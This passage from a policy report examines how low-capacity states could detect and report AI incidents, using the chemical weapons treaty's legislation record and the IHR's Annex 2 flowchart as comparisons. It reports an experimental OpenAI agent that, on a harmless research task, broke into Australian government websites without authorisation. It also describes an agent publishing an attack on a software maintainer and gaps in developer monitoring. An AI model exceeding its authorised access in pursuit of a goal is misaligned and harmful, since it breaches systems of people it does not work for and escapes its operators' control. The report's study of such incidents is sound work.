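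Some states that already had complete laws did not keep them current. Only 82 states had confirmed the change, so at least 48 of the 130 with complete laws had not. In Eastern Europe, where all 23 states count as complete, 12 had confirmed it, four were working on it and seven had shown no progress. In Africa, 13 of 52 states had confirmed it. The OPCW's headline count of complete laws does not drop when a law goes out of date, so it overstates how many states could enforce the current list.

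The new chemicals remain illegal as weapons even if the list is outdated. The treaty's basic rule allows toxic chemicals only for purposes that the treaty does not prohibit, and a national law that copies this rule covers unlisted chemicals too. Only the detailed rules become outdated, such as those on which imports a company must report and which laboratories need a licence. These rules matter a great deal for early warning because they specify what companies must send to the National Authority before anyone has committed a crime.

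Much probably depends on where a state has put the list. The OPCW reviewed national laws after the change and found at least four methods:

- The state attaches the list to the act itself, so that parliament may have to vote on every change.
- The state attaches it to regulations or administrative directives, which a ministry can usually amend.
- The state includes the chemicals in a national control list, such as one for goods with both civilian and military uses.
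- The law refers directly to the list in the treaty, so that a change may take effect at home without any further step.

The OPCW does not publish how quickly states using each method made the change, which would be the best test of the methods. The fourth method looks quickest in principle, but whether it works depends on the constitution, because some legal systems may not let an international decision alter a criminal offence without a domestic vote. Even where it works, somebody still has to tell customs officers and companies that the list has changed, and an office with high staff turnover may not do so.

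### Why bills stall

The OPCW gives five main reasons why states have not passed laws. In some countries, other problems seem more urgent. In some, an election brings in politicians who need to hear the case from the beginning. Elsewhere, the ministries involved disagree, fail to coordinate or do not know the next step. In several countries, officials leave and nobody has kept a usable record of the work. Finally, "a few" countries say they lack the expertise to draft a law.

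Most of the obvious remedies address the last reason, which is apparently the least common. Of the 27 states with no reported law, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW that a draft exists. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. A template such as the OPCW's 2008 model decree helps a ministry write a draft, but it doesn't get the draft onto parliament's agenda.

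The OPCW has other remedies too, some of them aimed at politicians. In the year to July 2025 it reviewed draft or existing laws for six states and held forums with Namibia and with São Tomé and Príncipe to go through its comments. It also held a conference for 23 African states without complete legislation, where delegates did role-play exercises and practised answering objections they might meet at home.

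Under its Influential Visitors Programme, the OPCW invites decision makers from a state that is close to passing a law. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, visited The Hague to discuss its bill and present a plan for adopting it. A visit addresses the low priority given to such laws more directly than a template does, but it takes a lot of effort for one country, and the OPCW held only one that year.

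A mentoring programme pairs an experienced National Authority with one that wants help, and the two visit each other. India worked with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. Sri Lanka already had complete legislation, so the programme evidently also covers other work, such as inspections and running the office.

The evidence that this help works is thin. The OPCW expects the mentoring visits to produce noticeable progress but has not yet shown that they do. It says closer contact with Pacific states contributed to Samoa's report that its law was now complete. Only two states, Samoa and the Philippines, entered the complete group that year, which is about the long-run average. São Tomé and Príncipe also submitted the text of its laws for the first time. But states that ask for help are probably the keenest to finish, so their progress doesn't prove that the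 help made the difference, and the OPCW offers no comparison with similar states that received none. Progress might also have been slower without the help.

### Does a state without a chemical industry need the law?

A parliament in a small island state with no chemical plants might reasonably ask why it should spend time on chemical weapons. The treaty partly addresses this concern by requiring only the initial measures from such a state, and an AI scheme could grade its duties in a similar way.

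Data on annual declarations give the objection some support. Members must declare each year's activities within 90 days of its end. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states had declared relevant activities for 2024 by the end of March 2026, and 11 more had filed a "nil" declaration, meaning that they had none. Comparing these filings with the OPCW's country list of laws shows that, of the 63 states without complete law, only 13 declared any activity, two filed nil declarations, and 48 filed nothing.

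Most of these 48 states probably had little to declare, but not filing a declaration is weak evidence that a state had nothing to declare. A state learns what its companies make and import partly by requiring them to report it, and many of these states have no such requirement. The OPCW also lists only the states that filed, so a state that owed a declaration and never sent one would look the same as a state that owed nothing.

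A country without chemical plants can still have trade to report. For 2024, Seychelles declared no plant sites, only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, which presumably reflect imports. The criminal part of the law also has little to do with industry. Forty members have not reported a full ban on chemical weapons that applies to people and companies. If somebody bought ingredients for a chemical weapon or prepared an attack in one of these countries, prosecutors might have to rely on a more general offence.

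Of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline. The table combines the OPCW's filing dates with the status of each state's law in July 2025 to show whether states with complete laws were more likely to file on time.

| Initial measures in law | States that declared activities for 2024 | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 15 | 19% |
| Some | 11 | 6 | 55% |
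| None reported | 2 | 0 | 0% |

States with partial law filed late much more often than states with complete law. The numbers are small, and the law may not be the cause, because a well-run government is likely both to pass laws and to meet deadlines. Kenya and Libya, the two states in the last row, filed on time with no implementing law on record, so an office can do at least some of its work without such a law.

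Some wealthy states also filed late. Belgium was one day late, Ireland two and Singapore four, while Denmark filed in mid-April. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Ten of the 21 late states filed within a month of the deadline. A delay of that length hardly matters for a yearly description of factories, but a report on an AI emergency could be useless if it arrived even a few days late.

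By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states had declared activities for 2025, compared with 69 at the same point a year earlier. Three states (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) had warned the OPCW that they expected difficulties, as its Executive Council has asked members to do since 2007. All three had been late the year before. Such a warning takes a small office almost no effort and lets the central body distinguish a delay from a failure to respond, but neither a warning nor filing on time shows that a government's declaration is true.

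Lack of industry is a weaker objection for AI. A state with no chemical plants has few places where a chemical accident could happen, but a state with no AI developer can still have hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI systems from abroad. Such a state would have good reason to leave out rules on licensing developers, but much less reason to leave out a duty on users of these systems to report what went wrong.

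### Writing a law for definitions that keep changing

The CWC's members had 180 days' notice of a single change to a list of chemicals, and five years later most had not confirmed that their law reflected it. AI definitions would probably change more often, as New York's rewritten definition of a reportable incident suggests. If a central body revised its criteria every two years and states updated their laws as slowly as the CWC's members did, many offices would be using criteria two or three versions old, and the same event would be reportable in one country but not in its neighbour.

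A state could reduce the problem by putting provisions that change slowly in an act and those that change quickly in regulations. The act would name the authority, let it demand records from companies, protect the secrets in those records, set penalties and allow a minister to make regulations. It would also impose a broad duty to report serious harm from an AI system, including kinds of system that nobody had foreseen, much as the CWC's general rule covers unlisted chemicals. The regulations would set computing thresholds, categories of incident and the reporting form. Parliament would first have to pass the power to make regulations, which 142 of the CWC's 193 members report having done in full for chemicals.

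Alternatively, the law could refer to the central body's criteria "as amended from time to time". This saves the most work, but it would let an international body change the duties of local companies, which a parliament may refuse to allow. As a compromise, each new version could take effect after a fixed period unless parliament objects. The law would then be updated even if a busy legislature did nothing, which is not the case under most present arrangements.

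The central body could help by changing its criteria on a fixed timetable and numbering each version. If every report stated which version the office had applied, recipients could at least see when a country's silence might be due to an old definition. The chemical weapons record also suggests asking states whether the latest version is in force and publishing their answers next to the count of complete laws.

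States could name an office before giving it legal powers. Kenya and Libya submitted their declarations on time without a dedicated law, perhaps because ordinary customs records and factory permits contained most of the information they needed. An AI authority without legal powers could likewise pass on whatever hospitals, companies and other agencies chose to tell it. But it would be in a weaker position than its chemical counterpart, because a customs officer can inspect a shipment of chemicals at the port, while an official in Nairobi cannot read the logs of a model running on servers abroad unless the developer agrees to share them.

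## Who learns of an AI incident first

For many AI incidents, the evidence is abroad in the logs of a developer or cloud provider, and a state that cannot see those logs has to wait for a company to contact it. In disease surveillance, a local doctor or nurse sees an unusual illness and a laboratory tests a sample, so the evidence is inside the country from the first day, even if staff misread the results. Training local officials therefore helps a state recognise an outbreak, but does much less to help it recognise an AI incident when it cannot see the logs.

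Australia was in that position in 2026. The case is unusually well documented because the government later released its internal correspondence at a senator's request.

### The Medicare portal breach

At around four or five in the morning Canberra time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health system. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

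OpenAI had given the agent a harmless task, as Gibson (2026) explains in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The agent was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had trouble finding the figures, it took steps to get them that OpenAI had not authorised. The agent was an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

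The delay can be divided into four periods using the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

| Period (Australian dates) | Who knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's review found the breach | At most 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | At least 29 days |
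| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI and parts of the Australian government, but not the prime minister's office or the AI Safety Institute | 9 days |
| 19 to 24 September | OpenAI and the senior levels of government, but not the public | 5 days |

The prime minister's announcement came 97 days after the breach, and the Australian government had received no notice for the first 83 of those days.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs to identify other organisations the agents had affected, and found the breach. Without the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might not have checked the June runs, and Australia might never have heard of the breach.

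OpenAI then waited about four weeks. It has said that it wanted to finish its investigation so it could report in full, and that it should have passed on its early results, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a small website that tracks such incidents. Under the IHR, by contrast, a state must notify first and send the details later.

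OpenAI sent the notice in a five-paragraph email that arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, mid-morning on 9 September in California. It went to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and found the message at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, more than 35 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it with the help of penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.

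Services Australia has a security operations centre with analysts on duty day and night, but the email went to a different inbox. A focal point with one well-known address could have avoided much of the delay after OpenAI decided to write, but not the first 83 days.

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and says Altman did not mention the breach. Meetings between senior leaders evidently do not replace a routine reporting channel.

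The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI's security team wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). But according to Gibson, the company's public statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. An office that closed the file after reading the email would have relied on a mistaken account. Besides a monitored inbox, a state therefore needs someone who can ask follow-up questions and check the answers against the agency's own systems. A low-capacity state might not have anyone who can do this.

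At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026), because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

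In November the Australian government backed all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than the article's title suggests. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review examined why Australia failed to notice the breach on its own.

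### Could Australia have found the breach itself?

Australia is not a low-capacity state in cybersecurity. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before. Yet nothing in the released timeline suggests that any Australian body noticed the breach before OpenAI's email. A ministry with two computer technicians and no night shift would have been even less likely to notice it.

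However, the agent did little that anyone would notice. OpenAI says it read files and settings, created a small test file, deleted nothing and set up no lasting access. If it had stopped Medicare payments, Services Australia would probably have known within hours. The case is good evidence that states can miss quiet intrusions, but only weak evidence that they would miss destructive ones.

The same review by OpenAI identified activity at three other Australian bodies, and these cases were even harder to see from the victim's side:

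- At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, the agent went through a public mapping tool, which returned internal logs and settings as well as public data.
- At Victoria's health department, agents retrieved survey statistics and reporting settings. OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to keep private.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and what the agents downloaded appears to have been public already.

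The organisation running the website could have mistaken much of this activity for an ordinary visitor's. In the Victorian case, neither OpenAI nor the department could have classified the incident alone, because OpenAI knew what its agents had taken but only the department knew its access policy. OpenAI's first list was also incomplete, since by October it had given notice of a sixth Australian government site.

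Anthropic told the Australian parliament's AI committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access*, 2026). This may well be correct, but Australia can do little to check it without access to the transcripts.

Australia at least got answers. Its prime minister spoke to Altman directly, executives appeared before a parliamentary committee, and OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. A country with a small market and little diplomatic influence might struggle to get a reply. A rule requiring developers to notify every affected state would probably help such a country more than it would help Australia.

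Some victims discover incidents themselves. GovAI found that the public learned of some recent incidents from the companies that were breached. But a technology company has security staff and detailed records of its own systems, and few ministries in low-capacity states have either.

### What each observer can see

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping how each type of incident develops and who can observe each stage. The table does this for low-capacity states. Its last column is a judgement based on who holds the evidence, not a measurement.

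| Observer | What it is well placed to see | What a low-capacity state could detect by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or cloud provider | An agent exceeding its instructions, theft of a model's weights, requests for help with a weapon | Almost nothing, unless the company operates there |
| Organisation using the AI system | Wrong decisions, outages, complaints from users | Obvious failures in its own public services |
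| Victim | Lost money or data, injury, a system that stops working | Visible damage, but probably not quiet intrusions |
| CERT | Similar attacks on several organisations | Attacks that victims report, though perhaps not the role of AI in them |
| Journalists and intelligence services | Covert influence campaigns, harms that companies have not disclosed | What the local press can investigate |

The first row contains the most dangerous events, including those that Gomez and her colleagues want escalated before anyone has confirmed harm. A low-capacity state would probably not detect any of them by itself at that stage. Its first local evidence might be an attack or an epidemic, and a warning is much less useful by then.

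Developers don't see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated detection. Filters check a model's inputs and outputs during use, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for failures that both have missed. These systems can produce more alerts than staff can check. They also have gaps. A 2025 study of incidents in generative AI cloud services found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. That study covers technical failures in commercial services, so the figure may not apply to agents that exceed their instructions or to harm outside the service. But it suggests that even a company with complete logs relies heavily on people to report problems.

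The evidence may also be spread over several companies. A hospital may use one firm's application, built on a second firm's model and running on a third firm's servers, and each firm sees part of what happened. If a ministry downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no logs of its use, and only the ministry could investigate. Low-capacity states that choose downloadable models to save money would therefore take on detection work that a foreign developer might otherwise do.

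A CERT usually depends on others to report incidents to it. In the Medicare case, the Australian Signals Directorate heard from Services Australia, which had heard from OpenAI, so even a strong national cyber agency was the third to know. It could then help with the forensic investigation and look for other affected government systems. A low-capacity state whose CERT exists formally but has few analysts would lack this help when it received a warning. The number of states with a CERT would therefore overstate how many could act on a notice, just as the number with a National Authority overstates how many have chemical weapons laws.

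A CERT could also respond correctly to an attack without recognising it as an AI incident. The victim's records may show what the intruder did but not whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. The focal point would then receive no report, even though the country had detected the attack and perhaps stopped it.

Covert influence campaigns are the clearest exception to the rule that developers see most. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only national intelligence services and investigative journalists detected them. The two authors want arrangements with such institutions in place beforehand. Few low-capacity states have an intelligence service that could uncover a foreign campaign like this, so they would depend on journalists or on a friendly government willing to share what it knows. An intelligence service may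 also be reluctant to pass a secret finding to an office whose job is to report incidents to an international body.

### Harm that only local people would notice

For intrusions by AI agents, the most useful information would flow from the developer to the affected state. This is the reverse of how the IHR network mainly works, and it would be a mistake to design the whole AI network around it.

A ministry might use a foreign AI system to screen applications for food aid, and the system might wrongly reject families from one district because their names follow an unfamiliar pattern. A health chatbot might get a dose wrong in a language that few of the developer's staff can read. The developer may have a record of both events, but the rejections would look routine and the chatbot's answer would look fluent. A local official might notice that one district has stopped receiving aid, and a nurse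 might notice several patients with the same symptoms. Like an outbreak, these failures can be detected from a cluster of local cases, so a low-capacity state may have better evidence of them than the developer.

Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people. Such harms are then discovered only if those affected report them, which may begin with a complaint to a company, a police report or a news story. None of these automatically reaches a focal point. For example, a mother whose child took the wrong dose would tell the clinic, and the clinic might blame the pharmacy.

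Other industries have found it worthwhile to collect reports from several kinds of observer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and gives several examples. In one emergency room, staff were the most frequent source of newly identified incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. A study of aircraft striking wildlife estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7%.

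Pesticides may be the closest comparison with AI, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer, in a field worker, a consumer or a river. The American network for reporting pesticide incidents includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, most state governments and several federal agencies. A low-capacity state could not copy a network of that size, nor the FAA's eight or more voluntary schemes for different kinds of aviation worker. It could more easily copy MedWatch, which collects American reports of problems with medicines through one main system, with different forms for different people. Such a system would help only if clinics and aid offices knew that it existed and suspected that software was to blame.

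Public databases of AI incidents fill part of the gap, but they probably help least where a low-capacity state needs them most. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The independent AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. Wei and Heim find that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

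Both methods favour places with active journalists and volunteers. The food aid case would reach the OECD's monitor only if a news outlet that the monitor covers reported it and named AI as a cause. It would reach the AI Incident Database if somebody knew of the database and submitted it. Countries with a small press, and languages in which few outlets publish online, are likely to be under-represented. Nobody can tell from the databases by how much, since they contain no record of the incidents they missed. A country's lack of entries is weak evidence that it has had no incidents.

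Local reports also matter to other countries, because the same fault may cause small incidents in several of them. Gomez and Machado point out that finding such patterns requires information from several providers, in compatible formats and under agreements to share it. If the faulty chatbot had given the same wrong dose elsewhere, a central body could connect the cases only if the focal points reported them, including cases that looked trivial locally but might reveal the pattern.

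In many cases, neither local institutions nor the developer could identify the incident alone. A clinic might know that three patients fell ill after using the same app, but only the developer could check whether the app had given other people the same advice. The focal point would have to ask a company abroad and get an answer in time to protect other patients. It would therefore need working contacts at the main developers and at hospitals and ministries in its own country.

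## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A focal point usually has to decide whether to report an event before anyone knows all the facts. Under the IHR, officials make this decision using a flowchart in Annex 2 called the decision instrument. Researchers have tested the flowchart on real and invented events, and their results suggest how a similar instrument for AI might perform in a small office.

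### How Annex 2 works

Four diseases are on a fixed list: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). A state must report even a single case of any of them, whatever the circumstances, as Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, explain. For any other event that might matter internationally, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

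1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If at least two of the four answers are "yes", the state must notify WHO. It must therefore report a serious and unexpected event even if nothing suggests that the event will cross a border. If fewer than two answers are "yes", the event is "not notified at this stage" (flowchart in Bahrain Ministry of Health, *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*), and officials reassess when they learn more. Officials must always ask the four questions about some dangerous diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever, but a case does not automatically require a report.

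The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. States must report any event that "may constitute" an emergency of international concern. Baker and Fidler describe such an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare one, after consulting the state and a committee of experts, so the focal point doesn't have to prove that an emergency exists.

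The previous rules, from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not apply to a new disease such as SARS. With open questions, countries can identify events that nobody thought to list. By December 2011, WHO's secure website had carried 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half concerned influenza, and the rest included contaminated heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) and an oil spill.

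### Whether offices agree

The best evidence on consistency comes from Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*. They invited 193 focal points to assess ten short, invented scenarios, and 142 did so between November 2009 and January 2010. The scenarios included arsenic in drinking water, injuries from an accidental explosion, and a pneumonia that had killed health workers. For each scenario, the focal points answered the four questions and said whether the state should notify WHO. Seven public health experts assessed the same scenarios separately, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts had given it.

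The experts considered five events notifiable and four not notifiable, and they disagreed about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. For each of the five notifiable events, between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed with the experts. For each of the four non-notifiable events, only 42% to 60% did, which is close to what guessing would produce.

One of the notifiable events was a case of wild polio, which is on the fixed list and requires no judgement. No event scored above 91%, so at least 9% of the offices did not say they should report the polio case. The offices had to answer the survey's four questions for polio too, which may have confused some of them.

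The rule about two "yes" answers is simple, but 64% of the offices broke it at least once. They gave two or more "yes" answers in 71% of their assessments, yet called only 66% of the events notifiable. The experts always followed the rule. If the offices had done the same, they would have identified about as many of the notifiable events but wrongly reported more of the others, so their judgement probably helped. In a real case, however, the freedom to depart from the rule would let an official under pressure leave out an event that it covers.

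Offices agreed when common sense was enough to settle the question, such as whether heavy arsenic contamination is serious. They disagreed when the answer depended on an undefined term. For example, they had to judge whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was "serious", but no threshold had been set. The question about international spread accounted for half of the cases in which offices were most evenly divided.

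The results are mildly encouraging for low-capacity states, because a country's income and how often its office used Annex 2 were associated with the office's score but together explained only 15% of the variation. Lack of practice may be a more common problem than lack of money, since 69% of the offices had used Annex 2 less than once a month or not at all in the past year. An AI office in a small state might need such an instrument even less often, so it would have to practise on invented cases.

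These offices had all the relevant facts and did not have to persuade a hospital to share its records or a minister to approve the report. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect this was due to barriers within countries rather than a faulty flowchart.

### Catching important events and raising false alarms

Two measures show how well an instrument sorts events. Sensitivity is the share of important events that it flags, and specificity is the share of unimportant events that it leaves out. An instrument that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

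In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) measured both on 175 real events. They took the events from a list covering 1940 to 2004, starting with the most recent. One investigator applied Annex 2 strictly, using only information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

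| | Experts: of international concern | Experts: not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2: report | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2: do not report | 2 | 49 |

Annex 2 flagged 44 of the 46 important events, a sensitivity of 96%. It left out 49 of the 129 unimportant ones, a specificity of 38%. Just over a third of the events it flagged (44 of 124) were important.

Edelstein and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than checking a false alarm. They add that it depends on the number of reports staying low. For AI, the trade-off could be much worse if incidents were numerous and few of them mattered. Suppose offices used an instrument as accurate as Annex 2 to assess 1,000 AI incidents, of which 50 were important. They would flag 48 of the important incidents and 589 of the others, or about 12 false alarms for each important incident flagged,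 compared with fewer than two in the study. Real officials would probably do better, because they would discard the most trivial incidents without using the flowchart.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' hindsight in 96% of cases on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. Edelstein and colleagues therefore suggest tightening the questions about seriousness and unusualness if WHO needs fewer false alarms. The question about spread caused the most difficulty in the survey by Haustein and colleagues, but that survey compared offices with each other, whereas Edelstein's study compared one person's predictions with experts' hindsight. Edelstein's evidence is also limited for poorer states, as only eight of the 175 events came from WHO's African region.

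### Events outside the health system

WHO also commissioned a review of how focal points used Annex 2. For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 focal points, mostly from low- and middle-income states, and received survey replies from 133. Annex 2 was always or usually useful, according to 95%. In a later survey by Packer and colleagues, 76% of the focal points that had notified WHO said they had based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2.

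They were much less positive about Annex 2 for events other than human disease. While 88% considered it fully relevant to smallpox, 45% said the same of chemical contamination and 27% of disease among animals. They also had less information about such events. Almost all of them received surveillance data from health agencies, but only 34% received any from environment agencies and 6% from energy agencies. An AI focal point could have the same problem, because it would need information from almost every part of government, as well as from companies.

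Two-thirds of the offices wanted more practice cases, and half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. They may have needed both more than they realised. In this survey, 88% rated their knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent, but most of the focal points that took Haustein and colleagues' test that same winter broke the annex's main rule.

### Decisions without recorded reasons

Decisions about real events are harder to study because an office may not record its reasons. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) examined 951 events. Of these, 340 came from within Australia, and tuberculosis, legionellosis and measles made up 69% of them. The records showed when the focal point heard of an event and which other countries it told, but not why it passed on some events and not others. The researchers also could not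 tell which events had gone to WHO.

As a result, nobody could work out from these records how sensitive or specific the Australian office's decisions were. Australia has a dedicated computer system for managing incidents, so the gap has little to do with money. Talwar and Kirk recommend that focal points write down their reasons and regularly compare their decisions with those of other countries. A new AI network could do this from the start, using a form to record the answer to each question and the information behind it. Filling in the form would take a small office only a few minutes per event.

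### A flowchart for AI incidents

No government or international body has adopted an equivalent of Annex 2 for AI, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in detail. An incident goes through eight criteria in order, with three possible results. "Escalate" calls for an international response. "Alert" means others should receive information or offer help. "Discard" means no international action, although national authorities may still act.

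| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard; if this is uncertain, continue and investigate |
| 2 | Is this type of system covered? | Continue, since no field is excluded |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has the developer lost control? | If any answer is yes, escalate immediately |
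| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5 | Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is it? | At level 4 or 5 of a five-level scale, escalate |
| 6 | Has it harmed people in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm is confirmed in two countries, if stopping the spread needs action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible; alert for other cross-border spread |
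| 7 | Has it done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was severe harm narrowly avoided, and could other systems have the same fault? | If both, alert; otherwise discard |

Under criterion 4, "recent" means within about 30 days if the shared cause is technical, such as the same model or training data, and within about 60 days if it is similar uses or users. For similar behaviour in different models, it means within about 90 days, because such a pattern takes longer to notice.

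Under Annex 2, the decision depends on the number of "yes" answers, whereas under the AI framework a single "yes" can be enough to escalate an incident. The AI framework is also more precise about what should happen next, but it has many more questions and requires someone who can answer them.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues worked ten documented incidents through the flowchart, along with invented variations.

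| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
| Users of chatbots showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
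| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
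| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No known role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| A person whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not considered a cause |

The flowchart worked best for distinct, severe events in which the role of AI was clear. The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, so the even split between escalations and other results does not predict how ordinary incidents would divide. They also had no independent panel to decide the right answers, so the test cannot show how sensitive or specific the flowchart is.

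Some of the results do not fit the framework's rules. Criterion 2 excludes no field, but the paper discards the Gaza case because it was military, despite estimating its severity at the highest level. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the person's account without telling the police. The paper uses this to argue for acting before harm is confirmed, yet its flowchart discards the incident.

Severity was also hard to score. In the test results, the Grok images reach level 3 in combination, but the paper's discussion puts them at level 4 or 5. The images escalated only because the harm had crossed borders. If one research team can give the same incident two scores, dozens of focal points would probably disagree at least as much over what counts as a "serious" rise in dengue.

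From this work, Gomez and colleagues identify three design patterns that can make a reporting system miss important incidents:

- The rules wait for confirmed harm, which the developer often cannot see. Criterion 3 deals with this by escalating a few kinds of event at once.
- The rules assess each incident separately. Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, and a system that judged them one at a time might never have escalated any. Criterion 4 adds related incidents together.
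- The rules use legal terms that officials cannot test quickly. To apply the EU AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, somebody must work out which legal obligations are relevant and what would breach each of them. The remedy is to agree on measurable substitutes before an incident happens.

Annex 2 largely avoids the problem of waiting for confirmed harm, because two of its questions are about risks. But some of its terms are hard to test, as the disagreements over "serious" and "significant risk" show.

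### A worked case

Suppose a low-income state pays a $20 cash benefit to 400,000 households each month. Its welfare ministry uses an AI agent, supplied from abroad, to remove duplicate entries from the payment register. The agent overwrites thousands of mobile-money numbers, so 60,000 households do not receive their benefit and some of the money goes to strangers. Local offices notice the complaints, and after nine days the ministry traces the fault to the agent and switches it off. The ministry can restore most of the records but cannot recover all the money.

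Annex 2 would cover this event only if the missed payments led to illness or hunger, so the table uses the annex's questions as if they applied to any kind of harm. "Developer" here includes the company that supplies the agent.

| Annex 2 question | What the focal point could answer | Needs the developer's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes | No |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes, the ministry has never seen this fault | No |
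| Risk of spread to other countries? | Unknown | Yes |
| Risk that other countries will impose restrictions, such as banning the agent? | Unknown | Yes |

The focal point has answered "yes" to two of the four questions, so it must report the event. It can do so without a reply from the developer, even though only the developer could help it answer the other two. If payments in this country often went wrong, an official might call the event ordinary, and the decision would then depend on the two unanswered questions.

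| AI framework question | What the focal point could answer | Needs the developer's data? |
|---|---|---|
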